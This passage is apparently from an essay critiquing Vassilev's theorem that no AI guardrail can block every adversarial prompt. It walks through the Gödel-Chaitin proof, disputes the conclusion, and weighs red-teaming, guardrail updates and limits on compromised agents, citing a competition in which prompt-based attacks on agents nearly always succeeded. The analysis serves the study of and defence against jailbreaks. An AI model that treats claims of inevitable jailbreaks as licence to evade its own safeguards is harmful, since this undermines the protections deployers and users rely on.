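*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) aims to establish these limits more firmly. The journal version (Vassilev, 2026) appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy on 14 May. Vassilev objects that earlier results, including those of Wolf and Glukhov, rely on strong assumptions that may not hold in practice. His own main assumption is that AI systems work by computation, and he calls his results the strongest and most general of their kind.

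He starts with a policy that blocks certain prompts and a "checker", which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem is that for any checker, there is some truth about the blocked prompts that the checker can never verify. The proof adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt produces a longer one that it should also block.
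2. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many computer programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts, it is true that no program that short can print them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this for even one prompt. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt.
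4. This search program is itself short. Only the number n in it changes, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so for a large enough n the program is shorter than n bits. It would have printed a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

The truth that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail will miss it. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow, because the prompts in the proof are by definition ones that the policy blocks, and the search program has to be able to list them.

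A chatbot that refuses every prompt shows the problem. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, and its checker can't verify some truths about the length of programs. Yet no prompt can jailbreak it. Such a chatbot is useless, but the theorem doesn't require the system to be useful. Linking unprovable statements to successful attacks would take further assumptions, such as the ones Wolf and Glukhov made.

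Real models accept prompts of limited length, and Vassilev gives a separate theorem for them. That theorem has the same gap and a second one. The search program must contain the guardrail, or some other means of listing what it blocks, and Vassilev doesn't estimate how long that would be. A prompt of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) is about four million characters, or 32 million bits. A guardrail that is a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. A search program containing it would be far longer than any prompt the model could accept. The contradiction would then disappear, because a program only slightly longer than a prompt can always print that prompt.

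If prompt length is limited, a complete list of harmful prompts also exists in principle. Vassilev rightly says that nobody could ever go through all the possibilities, but the reason is limited resources, not Gödel's theorem.

Public accounts have repeated the stronger claim. NIST announced in June 2026 that no AI system's rules can hold against every possible prompt, and Help Net Security ran nearly the same claim as a headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). No scholar appears to have published a reply to the proof. The claim may well be true of useful, general-purpose chatbots, given how many defences have failed, but the evidence for it is still mainly experimental.

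### How much protection is possible?

Even a flawless proof that perfect protection is impossible wouldn't show how much protection is achievable. A guardrail that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten billion are both imperfect, but only the second would stop most attackers. Similarly, no antivirus program can recognise all malicious software, but people still have good reason to run one.

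Vassilev accepts this, and in the NIST release he recommends using red teams to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continually updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He wants to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. He notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and a prompt that defeated the old guardrails may fail against the updated ones.

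Whether updates can make attacks that difficult is an empirical question. Vassilev compares undiscovered jailbreaks to "zero-day" flaws in ordinary software, which are unknown to defenders and have often taken the resources of a state to find and exploit. But he also says that human language offers effectively limitless ways to hide harmful intent. If so, blocking known prompts one by one may leave plenty of easy ones. Updates would help much more if each one blocked a whole family of attacks.

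Some attackers use simple methods. In a study of a commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues cite, attackers mostly cropped, masked or blurred images and didn't use the sophisticated optimisation common in research. A defence that stops only simple tricks could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, at least until attackers adapt.

Recent evidence on agents is less encouraging. Vassilev cites a 2025 study of a large public competition as showing a nearly perfect success rate for prompt-based attacks on agents. Xander Davies, his co-author on the NIST report, also co-wrote that study. A competition with many participants shows that somebody will probably get through. Judging Vassilev's economic argument also requires knowing how many attempts and hours each success took, and whether those numbers rise as developers update their defences. Until they rise a great deal, limiting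 what a compromised agent can do is the safest part of his advice, because it helps even when the guardrails fail.
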